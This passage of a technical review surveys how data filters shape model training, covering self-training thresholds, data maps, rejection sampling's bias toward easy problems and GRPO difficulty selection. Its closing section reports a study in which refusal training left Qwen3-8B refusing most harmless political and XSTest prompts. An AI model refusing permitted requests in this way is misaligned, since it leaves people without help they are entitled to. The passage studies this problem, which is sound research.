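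| Useful ones returned with corrected labels | 38.50% | 34.94% | 38.03% |

Returning the images with their original pseudo-labels was worse than leaving them out, though the difference was negligible for FreeMatch. With corrected labels, the useful images reduced the error in all three methods. Randomly chosen rejected images with corrected labels helped only FreeMatch, so better labels alone were not enough. In another run, with 200 labels, the researchers returned images with the model's original probabilities for every category instead of a single pseudo-label. Test accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.4%, so even uncorrected predictions may help when they preserve the model's uncertainty.

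Because these results come from a comparison with a differently trained model, they show how much worse the model performs near the boundary when a threshold is used, but not whether the threshold changed the model's behaviour there.

### Asking a person about the uncertain cases

In active learning, the developer also starts with few labels and many unlabelled examples, but a person supplies the new labels, so the developer must decide which examples are worth that person's time. Uncertainty sampling selects the examples about which the current model is least confident. For a yes-or-no classifier, these score near 0.5, so a self-training threshold would reject them first. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) traces uncertainty sampling to a 1994 paper by David Lewis and William Gale.

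Self-training avoids uncertain examples because the model labels the data itself and is likely to label these examples wrongly. In active learning, a person labels the data and can correct the model where it is unsure, so the same examples are the most valuable, as long as people can label them reliably.

This advantage can disappear when the developer can label only a few examples. Suppose a learner knows that the Gaussian example contains two groups, centred on −1 and 1, but not which group is positive. A label at $x=0$, the most uncertain point, is equally likely to be yes or no under either arrangement, so it gives no information. A label at $x=1$, in the middle of a group, indicates the correct arrangement 88% of the time. Uncertainty scores are also least reliable at this stage, because the model producing them has been trained on almost no labels. In data-pruning theory, easy examples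 are likewise the better ones to keep when data are scarce.

Lu, Xie and colleagues (2024) write in *Boundary Matters* that active-learning methods designed for training from scratch run into difficulty when used to fine-tune pretrained image models, mainly because the labelling budget is small and small selections are biased. They cite Hacohen and colleagues (2022), among others. A more recent method makes the selection resemble the whole pool, but it favours crowded regions, and its choices become redundant as the budget grows.

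Their own method divides the budget. It first picks central examples to represent each group in the pool, then picks examples near the boundaries between groups. To find these, it calculates

$$\text{boundary score}=\frac{d_{\text{other}}-d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{other}},\,d_{\text{own}})}$$

where $d_{\text{own}}$ is an example's average distance to the rest of its group and $d_{\text{other}}$ its distance to the nearest centre of another group. A low score means that the example is near a boundary. The method discards outliers before it scores anything, and after each choice it removes the chosen example's closest neighbours so that the selection does not pile up in one place. Lu and colleagues report an improvement over the previous best method of nearly 3% on CIFAR-100 and about 1% on ImageNet. Their method needs no labels until the selection is complete.

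### Data maps

Data maps sort examples by how a model responds to them during training. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct label of each example after every pass through the data. Over $E$ passes, they define an example's confidence and variability as

$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i\mid x_i)-\mu_i\big)^2}$$

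An example is easy to learn if the model gives its correct label probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 during training. One with 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08 is hard to learn, and one with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 is ambiguous because the probability fluctuates. Most examples in the mapped datasets were easy to learn.

They then trained new models, each on one third of a dataset. The main test used WinoGrande, a set of sentences that each have a blank to fill in using common sense. The in-distribution questions came from WinoGrande itself, and the out-of-distribution questions came from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older collection by other researchers. Scores are lower on WinoGrande because its makers filtered out predictable test questions.

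| Training data | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Easiest third (highest confidence) | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third chosen by uncertainty sampling | 75.7% | 85.7% |
| Hardest third (lowest confidence) | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The easiest third gave the worst result on both tests. The ambiguous third came within one point of the full dataset on WinoGrande and beat it on the outside questions. Results on three other datasets were similar. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the ambiguous third scored 63.5% on an outside test, compared with 60.4% for a random third and 61.8% for the full dataset. Selecting these examples saves no computation, because the developer must first train on the full dataset to find them.

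Ambiguous examples became less useful than random ones when the training set was small. The model learned well from the most ambiguous 25% or more of WinoGrande, but with 17% or less it did no better than chance, even after several restarts. It still learned something from random selections of similar size. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples, the model learned, and it did better on WinoGrande questions than a model trained on a random selection. Replacing too many of the ambiguous examples reduced accuracy again.

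Data maps measure how difficult each example is for the model being trained, not how a separate filter would score it. The experiment therefore shows the downside of a keep filter only if the filter and the model are confident about the same examples.

### Low-confidence instructions

In *Low-Confidence Gold*, Cai, Li and Dong (2025) applied a similar preference to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a language model to follow requests. They started with Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers written by another language model. They grouped the instructions by meaning and trained a small classifier to predict each instruction's group, using examples close to the centres of the groups. They stopped training after three passes so that the classifier would stay uncertain about unusual instructions. From each group, they then took the examples on which the classifier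 had the lowest confidence, always below 0.7, to make a training set of about 6,000.

The table gives scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to a set of questions from 1 to 10.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.64 | 3.42 |
| All 52,000 examples | 4.02 | 3.72 |
| Random 6,000 | 4.31 | 3.91 |
| Low-confidence 6,000 | 4.89 | 4.96 |
| Low-confidence 1,000 | 4.87 | 4.78 |

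The low-confidence scores come from a version that used DistilBERT, a small language model, as the classifier. Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier, gave a higher score of 5.09 with Mistral. Selecting instructions by group alone scored 4.28 with Mistral, about the same as random selection, so grouping does not seem to explain the gain by itself. The scores on other benchmarks are less dependable for Llama 3, because the paper prints the same figures for random selection with both models, probably by mistake.

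The classifier's confidence here measures how clearly an instruction belongs to one group of topics, not whether the answer is good. A low score might indicate a request that combines two tasks, and an instruction with a low score could easily pass a quality filter. Cai and colleagues found that their low-confidence selection beat a random one, but they did not train on the instructions with the highest confidence, so their results do not show that uncertain examples beat confident ones.

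### Learning to say "I don't know"

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, found the opposite preference when they taught language models to abstain from questions the models could not answer. The usual method is to ask a model many questions and mark each as known or unknown by whether it answered correctly. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the correct answers to the known questions and to reply "I don't know" to the unknown ones. Some of these marks are wrong, because a model can guess correctly or give a right answer in the wrong format.

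The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the model's internal activity on that question. They used the probe to label a new set of questions as known or unknown, then fine-tuned the model only on the quarter farthest from the probe's decision boundary. For comparison, they also trained on a middle quarter and on the nearest quarter. The score below combines how well the model answers known questions with how well it abstains on unknown ones. Both columns show results for Qwen3-8B trained on TriviaQA questions, so the Natural Questions column measures performance on a different dataset.

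| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |

Keeping only the clearest cases, those farthest from the boundary, helped up to a point. The TriviaQA score rose from 75.4 with the farthest 75% of the questions to 77.6 with the farthest 25%, but fell to 68.1 with the farthest 6.25%, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of data. They attribute the difference between the quarters to label noise near the boundary. To support this, they divided the questions into ten groups by distance and checked the probe's predictions on each. In the nearest group, the probe had a less than 60% chance of ranking a known question above an unknown one, compared with 50% for guessing.

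The quarters may also have differed in their balance of known and unknown questions. An and colleagues show that this balance in the training data affects a model's willingness to answer, but they do not say whether it was the same in each quarter. They also average their scores over all the test questions, so it is unclear how the model trained on distant questions handled those near the boundary.

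### More accurate and too confident

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, separated hard examples from wrong labels in a small experiment. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on 1,536 examples from SNLI, using a method that saves memory by estimating each update from the loss at two nearby settings of the weights. They changed the labels of about 10% of the examples. To find the hard examples among the rest, they trained with a cap on how much any one example could change the model, and counted how often each example reached it. The hard examples were those with unchanged labels that reached the cap more than 375 times in 10,000 steps, about 15% of the training set. They then trained new models, without the cap, on different parts of the data.

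| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 77.6% |
| Without the hard examples | 78.3% |
| Without the changed labels | 80.4% |
| Without either | 81.5% |

Removing the wrong labels made the larger difference. Then also removing the hard examples raised accuracy by a further 1.1 points, which could partly be chance. The paper gives no spread for this comparison, but in another experiment on SNLI the standard error over five runs was 0.37 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between single runs.

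Removing the hard examples had a clearer effect on confidence. The share of the model's predictions with a confidence above 0.93 rose from about 23% to more than 53%. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, far too little to justify that increase. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points.

This can happen because the training loss is higher for confident errors. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, its loss on that example is 4.6, compared with only 0.9 if it gives that answer a probability of 0.6. Hard examples therefore train a model to be less confident on similar cases. If a filter removes those examples, nothing in the training data penalizes high confidence on such cases.

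If the new model is then used as the next filter, its overconfidence lets more examples pass the same threshold. Leaving out 15% of the examples also changed the confidence of the model's predictions across the test set, which complicates the idea that a model stays unchanged outside the cases it trained on.

Gollapudi and colleagues also tried removing more of the data. They ranked examples by their loss in a first round of training and retrained on those with the lowest loss. On both SNLI and a set of film reviews, accuracy was highest when they removed 10% of the examples and fell steadily as they removed more.

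### How much label noise explains

The best evidence that labels matter comes from Jiang and colleagues, who returned rejected images to training under the same selection rule but with different labels. Correcting the labels reduced the error by 3.3 to 6.7 points, enough that adding the images helped rather than hurt in all three methods.

Label noise could also explain the difference between the abstention study and the data maps. In the abstention study, the labels for the nearest questions came from a probe that was close to guessing. People had labelled the data behind the maps, and WinoGrande's labels had been checked carefully. Swayamdipta and colleagues did find that wrong labels are concentrated among the hard examples. A simple detector flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample and found that 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled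 or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. But even if every flagged example fell in the hardest third, they would make up only 9% of it, so training on that third could still work well.

Some borderline examples have no single right label, so better labeling cannot fix them. If a model answers a question correctly on half of its attempts, labeling the question either "known" or "unknown" teaches the model something false. A target that expresses the uncertainty would be more accurate, which may be why the original probabilities did better than the original pseudo-labels in the image experiments.

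Mislabelled examples are harder to separate from difficult ones in the overconfidence study. The researchers describe the 15% as correctly labelled but difficult, yet one example they print was hard enough to belong to that group and is plainly mislabelled in the original dataset. Its label marks "a child was there" as following from a description of an excavator digging a hole. Another example describes people in a brightly lit city street, and readers could reasonably disagree about its label. Some of the 1.1 points may therefore come from removing mislabelled examples.

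The amount of data matters as well. When Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the ambiguous selection from 25% of the WinoGrande dataset to 17%, the labels were no worse, but the model failed to learn until they added easy examples. Removing the suspected errors from WinoGrande made little difference to accuracy because there were so few. A developer with a large set of reliable labels has good reason to keep the uncertain examples. With few examples or unreliable labels, a stricter filter can raise average accuracy, but the model may become overconfident on the cases the filter removed.

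## Keeping only answers that pass a correctness check

Much of the damage in self-training comes from wrong labels, and for some tasks developers can catch nearly all of them. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a programming task comes with tests, a program can check every answer that a model writes. Developers then often use rejection sampling, which has three steps:

1. The model writes $k$ answers to each problem.
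2. The checker discards the wrong ones.
3. The model trains on the rest with the usual supervised loss.

This method filters the model's own answers, keeping only those that pass a check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a version called rejection sampling, in which a reward model, trained to score answers, does the checking. The textbook calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its area.

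For a single problem $x$, the effect is simple. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes the answer $y$, and let $v(x,y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that training on the accepted answers moves the model toward a target distribution, which we can write as

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

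where $p(x)$ is the model's success rate on the problem. The target is the original model with its wrong answers deleted and its correct ones scaled up to fill the space. The distortion comes from how many accepted answers each problem contributes.

### Why easy problems fill the training set

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $k$ attempts yield $kp$ correct answers on average. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, in which case the problem is left out of the training set.

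With four attempts per problem, a problem with $p=0.9$ yields 3.6 correct answers on average and drops out of the training set 0.01% of the time. A problem with $p=0.05$ yields 0.2 correct answers on average and drops out 81% of the time. If the pool holds equal numbers of both, the easy problems supply 95% of the training examples.

Even if the checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, the sample is still skewed toward easy problems, because the model produces few correct answers to the hard ones. The checker is certain about every answer, so these problems are hard for the model without being borderline cases for the checker.

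With 64 attempts per problem, the hard problem drops out of the training set less than 4% of the time, but the easy one still contributes 18 times as many answers on average (57.6 against 3.2). Keeping at most one answer per problem removes most of that imbalance when the number of attempts $k$ is large, but with only four attempts the easy problem is more than five times as likely to enter the training set.

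As with GPT-3's random acceptance, importance weighting could restore the original proportions on average. Each answer would get a weight of $1/p$, but problems that the model never solved would still be missing.

Coverage varies widely. In *LightReasoner* (2025), models made one attempt at each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and solved between 4,000 and 7,000 of them, depending on the model. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters made eight attempts at each of 6,000 ranking prompts and produced an acceptable answer to 1,940, or 32%. A model with 8 billion parameters did no better, producing an acceptable answer to 1,912.

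### Sampling hard problems more

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the skew. It examined a subset of MetaMathQA, a popular training set built by rejection sampling with GPT-3.5. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Level 5, the hardest, was the largest group in the original training set, but only 10.5% of the answers in the MetaMathQA subset were to Level 5 problems, and 51.1% of Level 5 problems had no correct answer there.

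A small model could solve many of the missing problems. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, which has 7 billion parameters, solved 90% of a set of MATH problems at least once when it made more than 100 attempts at each. Tong and colleagues used this model to build three training sets of about 590,000 examples each. For the first, the model made the same number of attempts at every problem. For the second, it continued until each problem had 40 correct answers. For the third, the target number of correct answers rose with the model's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest problems. They then fine-tuned four base models on each set.

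| Base model | MATH, equal attempts | MATH, equal answers | MATH, more answers for hard problems | GSM8K, equal attempts | GSM8K, more answers for hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.7% | 43.5% | 45.5% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.6% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% | 90.3% | 89.6% |

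Favouring hard problems raised accuracy on MATH by almost 7 points in the two weaker models. Tong and colleagues attribute the much smaller gain in the other two to extensive mathematical pretraining. If those models already had most of the skills in the training problems, new problems would help them more than new answers to old ones. All four models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on the easier GSM8K problems.

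One correct answer per hard problem was not enough. When the researchers added an answer for each problem missing from the set built with equal attempts per problem, accuracy on MATH barely changed. But in a small training set weighted toward hard problems, ensuring that each easy problem had at least one answer raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points. A training set can therefore cover nearly every problem and still contain too few solutions to hard problems to teach the model much.

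The model generated about 150 million extra answers, which took around 160 days of computing on a single A100 graphics processor.

### Repeated rounds and the narrowing tail

In self-improvement, a developer repeats rejection sampling, using each round's fine-tuned model to write the answers for the next. Ding, Xi and colleagues ran this loop on mathematics problems with four base models in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024). With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models performed worse than after ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions. More attempts helped, but most of the gain came in the first round, and the models stopped improving after the third.

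Compared with the original solutions, the models' own correct answers were shorter, more predictable and less often about difficult problems. Ding and colleagues call this gradual loss of rare, difficult cases "tail narrowing". To test whether the missing problems mattered, they added a reference solution for every problem a model had failed to solve. This improved the results at every number of attempts.

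Repeated rounds of filtering and training don't necessarily skew the data further toward easy problems. If training on easy solutions also raises the success rate on hard problems, more hard solutions will pass the check in the next round. The skew will then shrink unless the success rate on easy problems rises by at least as large a proportion. For example, if the success rates are 0.9 on easy problems and 0.05 on hard ones, an increase of 0.05 in both would cut the ratio between them from 18 to 9.5.

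Ding and colleagues compared several ways of recovering the tail. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, as average accuracy on test questions from three datasets used in training.

| Source of the training answers | Answers sampled | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | none | | 37.3% |
| 8 attempts per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 128 attempts at hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
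| Hint: the final answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Hint: the full solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Hint: the first steps of the solution | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Showing the model only the first steps of a solution worked best, even though it solved fewer problems than either of the other hints, so coverage alone does not explain the results. Ding and colleagues observed that a model that has seen the full solution can copy its conclusion and skip steps. The correctness check would still accept such an answer, because it covers only the final result. A model shown only the first steps has to work out the rest, and its answers seem to be better training material.

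### How recent pipelines recover lost problems

The simplest remedy is still to make more attempts, but only where they are needed. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, give an example schedule of 2 attempts at every problem, 10 more at those still unsolved, and 100 more at whatever remains. A problem with a 5% success rate then drops out only 0.3% of the time. On average it yields 3.3 correct answers, compared with 1.9 for a problem with a 90% success rate, so the schedule reverses the skew. (The pipeline then selects among the correct answers by length, which may change these numbers.)

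Other pipelines help the model solve the hard problems. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had a large model write solutions to planning problems for smaller models to learn from. When the large model's first four attempts at a problem all failed, they gave it more attempts over five rounds, with five solved problems in the prompt. In a separate experiment, the smaller models wrote their own solutions and received the correct answer as a hint when they failed. This use of hints comes from STaR, a self-improvement method published in 2022.

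A failed attempt can also contain useful work. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to fix software bugs over many steps. Standard rejection sampling discards the whole run if the final fix fails its tests. The researchers instead kept the failed runs and had a second model judge each step. Steps it judged bad stayed in the context of the model being trained but did not count toward the loss, so that model could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, this improved the share of bugs fixed by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for discarding failed runs.

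Some developers now deliberately skew the data the other way, toward harder problems. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) and *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) both split each source's problems into an easier and a harder group, discard the easier group, and take more examples from the sources with harder problems.

### Whether easy problems teach hard ones

All this effort is worthwhile only if training on easy problems fails to improve performance on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that it often works almost as well as training on hard problems. They tested models only on hard questions and measured

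$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Untrained}}$$

where each term is the model's accuracy after learning from easy questions, hard questions or none. Across four datasets and six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, Llama 2 70B usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap.

In those main experiments, the model saw eight or ten examples in its prompt and its weights did not change. Fine-tuning an adapter on 160 examples gave similar results on three of the datasets but weaker transfer on GSM8K. Transfer also weakened as the examples got easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap from eighth-grade examples and 57% from third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. That would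 explain why so few are enough, but it also means we can learn little from the results about teaching a new skill.

They also found that when annotators mislabel 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones, training on the easy ones gives higher accuracy even on hard, college-level questions. A correctness checker removes most of that advantage.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested rejection sampling. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions to MATH problems from Levels 1 to 3, then applied ReST-EM, a repeated form of rejection sampling, to problems from the same levels. Accuracy on easy test problems rose from 28.2% to 33.2%, while accuracy on hard ones (Levels 4 and 5) went from 12.2% to 12.6%. With a different set of initial solutions, easy accuracy rose from 44.1% to 50.4% and hard accuracy went from 14.9% to 14.5%. The test has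 about 262 hard problems, so each change in hard accuracy is one problem.

The claim about keep filters predicts this pattern, with hard problems in place of borderline ones. The test was stricter than the conditions in most pipelines because the training set had no hard problems, whereas ordinary rejection sampling keeps a few.

Leaving hard problems out of the initial fine-tuning lowered scores less. Models trained only on Levels 1 to 3 scored 0.8 to 3.2 points lower on the whole test than models trained on all five levels. Some of that difference may be due to the smaller training set, since Levels 1 to 3 contain less than half of the problems.

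The ability to judge answers transferred from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to write them. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model to check each step of solutions to easy problems, then used its scores to train the 7-billion-parameter model on problems of every level. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, a gain of seven problems. But with the other set of initial solutions, one training method that used such scores on all levels reduced accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7%.

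### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that the earlier studies overestimated transfer because they measured difficulty for people. They measured it for language models, using public results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets. They fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly as

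$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. Fitting all the results at once gives a difficulty for every question, and the ranking hardly changed when the researchers used only a quarter of the models.

Human and model difficulty were mostly weakly correlated. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between model difficulty and answer length on MATH, and most were close to zero. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A training set of questions that are easy for people can therefore contain many that are hard for models, which would make transfer look stronger than it is.

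Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Improvements transferred best to neighbouring bins and weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. At large gaps, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, did well on nearby bins but much worse from the sixth bin onward. Training on the hardest questions in BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, also made the model worse at easy ones.

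Training on any part of ARC, a set of school science questions, made almost no difference to performance on the other bins. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well, but the Llama models showed no improvement on most bins. Wrong labels probably don't explain the failures, since the researchers found only five in the hardest bin of GSM8K, less than 4% of it.

This measure of difficulty is closer to what rejection sampling selects on, because a model's own success rate determines which problems are kept. The training sets were less realistic, because each model was trained on only one bin, whereas rejection sampling produces a mixture weighted toward easy problems. The bins were also small, with fewer than 140 questions each for ARC and GSM8K. The experiment shows what happens in the extreme case, where no hard problems remain.

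The amount of data may also matter. Liu and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by solution length and separated two sources of error: how poorly a model learns the kind of problem it trains on, and how much that kind differs from the test problems. Hard problems are more like those in a hard test, but a model needs more examples to learn them. That would explain why they begin to help only as the training set grows, and why adding a single answer for each hard problem helped so little in *DART-Math*.

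Transfer can be much stronger when the easy and hard cases call for the same skill. *MetaLint* (Naik, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) trained models to find violations of coding rules, using labels from linters, which are programs that detect violations by matching fixed patterns. It then tested them on rules that linters cannot check. One such rule recommends a secure random-number function for security-sensitive code, and pattern matching cannot identify which code is security-sensitive. A 4-billion-parameter model's detection score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 25.9% to 70.4%.

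Two features of this training probably helped. Each prompt described the rule to apply, so the model practised following a description instead of learning a fixed list of rules. The researchers also used preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, so the model learns from rejected answers too, unlike in plain rejection sampling. They found that supervised fine-tuning tended to reinforce memorized rules, while preference optimization encouraged the model to go beyond them.

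### Why reinforcement learning needs mixed outcomes

Reinforcement learning also samples several answers and checks them, but it gives easy problems much less influence. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for reasoning models, the model writes a group of answers to one problem and each receives a reward $r_i$, usually 1 or 0. Each answer's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

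Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers has mixed results with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. The table compares this with rejection sampling for four answers.

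| Success rate | Average answers kept by rejection sampling | Chance of a mixed group in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 19% |

A problem that the model has almost mastered contributes the most examples to rejection sampling and almost nothing to GRPO.

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) estimated each problem's difficulty from the base model's success rate, selected a tenth of the problems in four different ways, and trained with GRPO on each selection for the same number of steps. The table gives the gain in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points.

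| Tenth used for training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Middle | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Random | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Hardest | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

The paper's summary reports gains of up to 47% from the hardest tenth and 3% to 15% from easy examples, although the largest gain in its main results is 39.4 points, for Qwen3-14B. Training on the hardest tenth worked best for every model, but a random tenth came within 5 points of it. The main finding is that three of the models learned little from easy problems. Llama 3.1 8B, which started with a much lower score, learned nearly as much from the easiest tenth as from the hardest.

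Mixed groups explain much of this. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of the training steps on the hardest tenth had mixed results, compared with under 4% on the easiest. For Llama, even the easiest tenth produced mixed results 21% of the time. Across models and selections, the share of mixed steps accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on the hardest tenth improved on a much harder competition test, by one question out of 15.

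"Hardest" here means the hardest tenth of a fairly easy dataset. In a harder dataset, that tenth might contain only problems that the model never solves, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. When the reward is 1 or 0 and the model's success rate is $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 0.5$. *DARE* (2026) therefore samples mostly problems of medium difficulty, while giving every problem some chance of selection. *Think2Listen* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about audio, takes half of its problems from the medium range and a fifth from hard ones that the model has solved at least once. It draws the rest at random from the whole pool, so easy and unsolved problems still appear.

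Favoring medium-difficulty examples may be one reason why reinforcement learning often generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tested this idea by fine-tuning image-and-text models on easy, medium or hard examples, without reinforcement learning. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on hard photographs from ImageNet raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 7.08% but lowered it by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in drawings and other styles. Medium examples improved accuracy on familiar images with little or no loss on unfamiliar ones. Easy examples kept performance on unfamiliar images stable but led to smaller gains on familiar ones.

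## Refusal training and the requests its filters drop

Developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests rely on a guard classifier to judge its responses, because a program can't check them against an answer key as it can with mathematics problems. The procedure otherwise resembles rejection sampling, and a prompt drops out of the training set if the guard accepts none of the model's responses to it.

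Lee and colleagues put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt because a model that tends to comply otherwise writes few refusals. In a version without the instruction, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the prompt only if the guard judged all five safe. If each answer passes independently with probability $\alpha$, the prompt is kept with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 59% for $\alpha=0.9$ and 3% for $\alpha=0.5$. The filter therefore keeps mostly prompts that the model already handles safely.

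Training on those prompts did not help. Lee and colleagues average four failure rates: the share of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests, and the share of harmless *XSTest* prompts refused. For Qwen3-8B, this average was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on the data made without the instruction, and 4.5% after training on the data made with it. Some of the difference may come from the answers rather than the choice of prompts, because the instruction also changes what the model writes.

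### Harmful prompts that yield no refusal

With the instruction in place, the guard rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues used the same model and a similar instruction, but after one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. Their prompts were requests for political persuasion, such as propaganda or a one-sided argument, which Qwen3-8B rarely refuses. Their filter, WildGuard, also accepted only answers it classified as refusals, whereas the guard in the earlier work accepted any answer it classified as safe.

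López-Ávila and colleagues supplied the missing refusals in two ways. One was to retry each failed prompt, once with the same instruction and then twice with a stronger one, which left 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. The other was to attach a stock refusal, which mentions no particular topic, taken from another prompt's accepted answer.

The researchers suggest that the dropped prompts may be the hardest ones, but they did not test this, and the counts are not enough to tell. If every prompt had the same 19.88% chance of failing on each attempt, four attempts would leave $0.1988^4\approx 0.16\%$ of the prompts without a refusal, close to the 0.20% that remained. In that case, the first attempt dropped a fifth of the prompts more or less at random. But the later attempts used a stronger instruction, which may have recovered prompts that were harder. The researchers did not log how many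 prompts were recovered at each step, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### What the completed data taught

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the refusals completed by retries. After four passes through the data, the model refused 84.75% of new harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. On three general collections of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe answers also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%. The model refused 74% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, up from 2%.

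Models are known to learn to refuse broadly from a small number of examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*'s summary of earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a model often answers about 95% of toxic prompts safely when only about 5% of its training examples are refusals. The new result shows that this learned refusal also extends to prompts the model should answer.

To measure refusal on requests closer to the target topic, López-Ávila and colleagues built 1,539 test pairs of political requests. The requests in each pair concern the same subject, but one asks for information and the other for persuasion or manipulation. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B after 12 passes. Its second column covers the harmless request in each pair, and "general harmless prompts" are 5,000 prompts from the existing SafeChain dataset.

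| Training data | Harmful political prompts refused | Harmless political prompts refused | *XSTest* prompts refused | Unsafe answers to other harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Refusals completed by retries | 83.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
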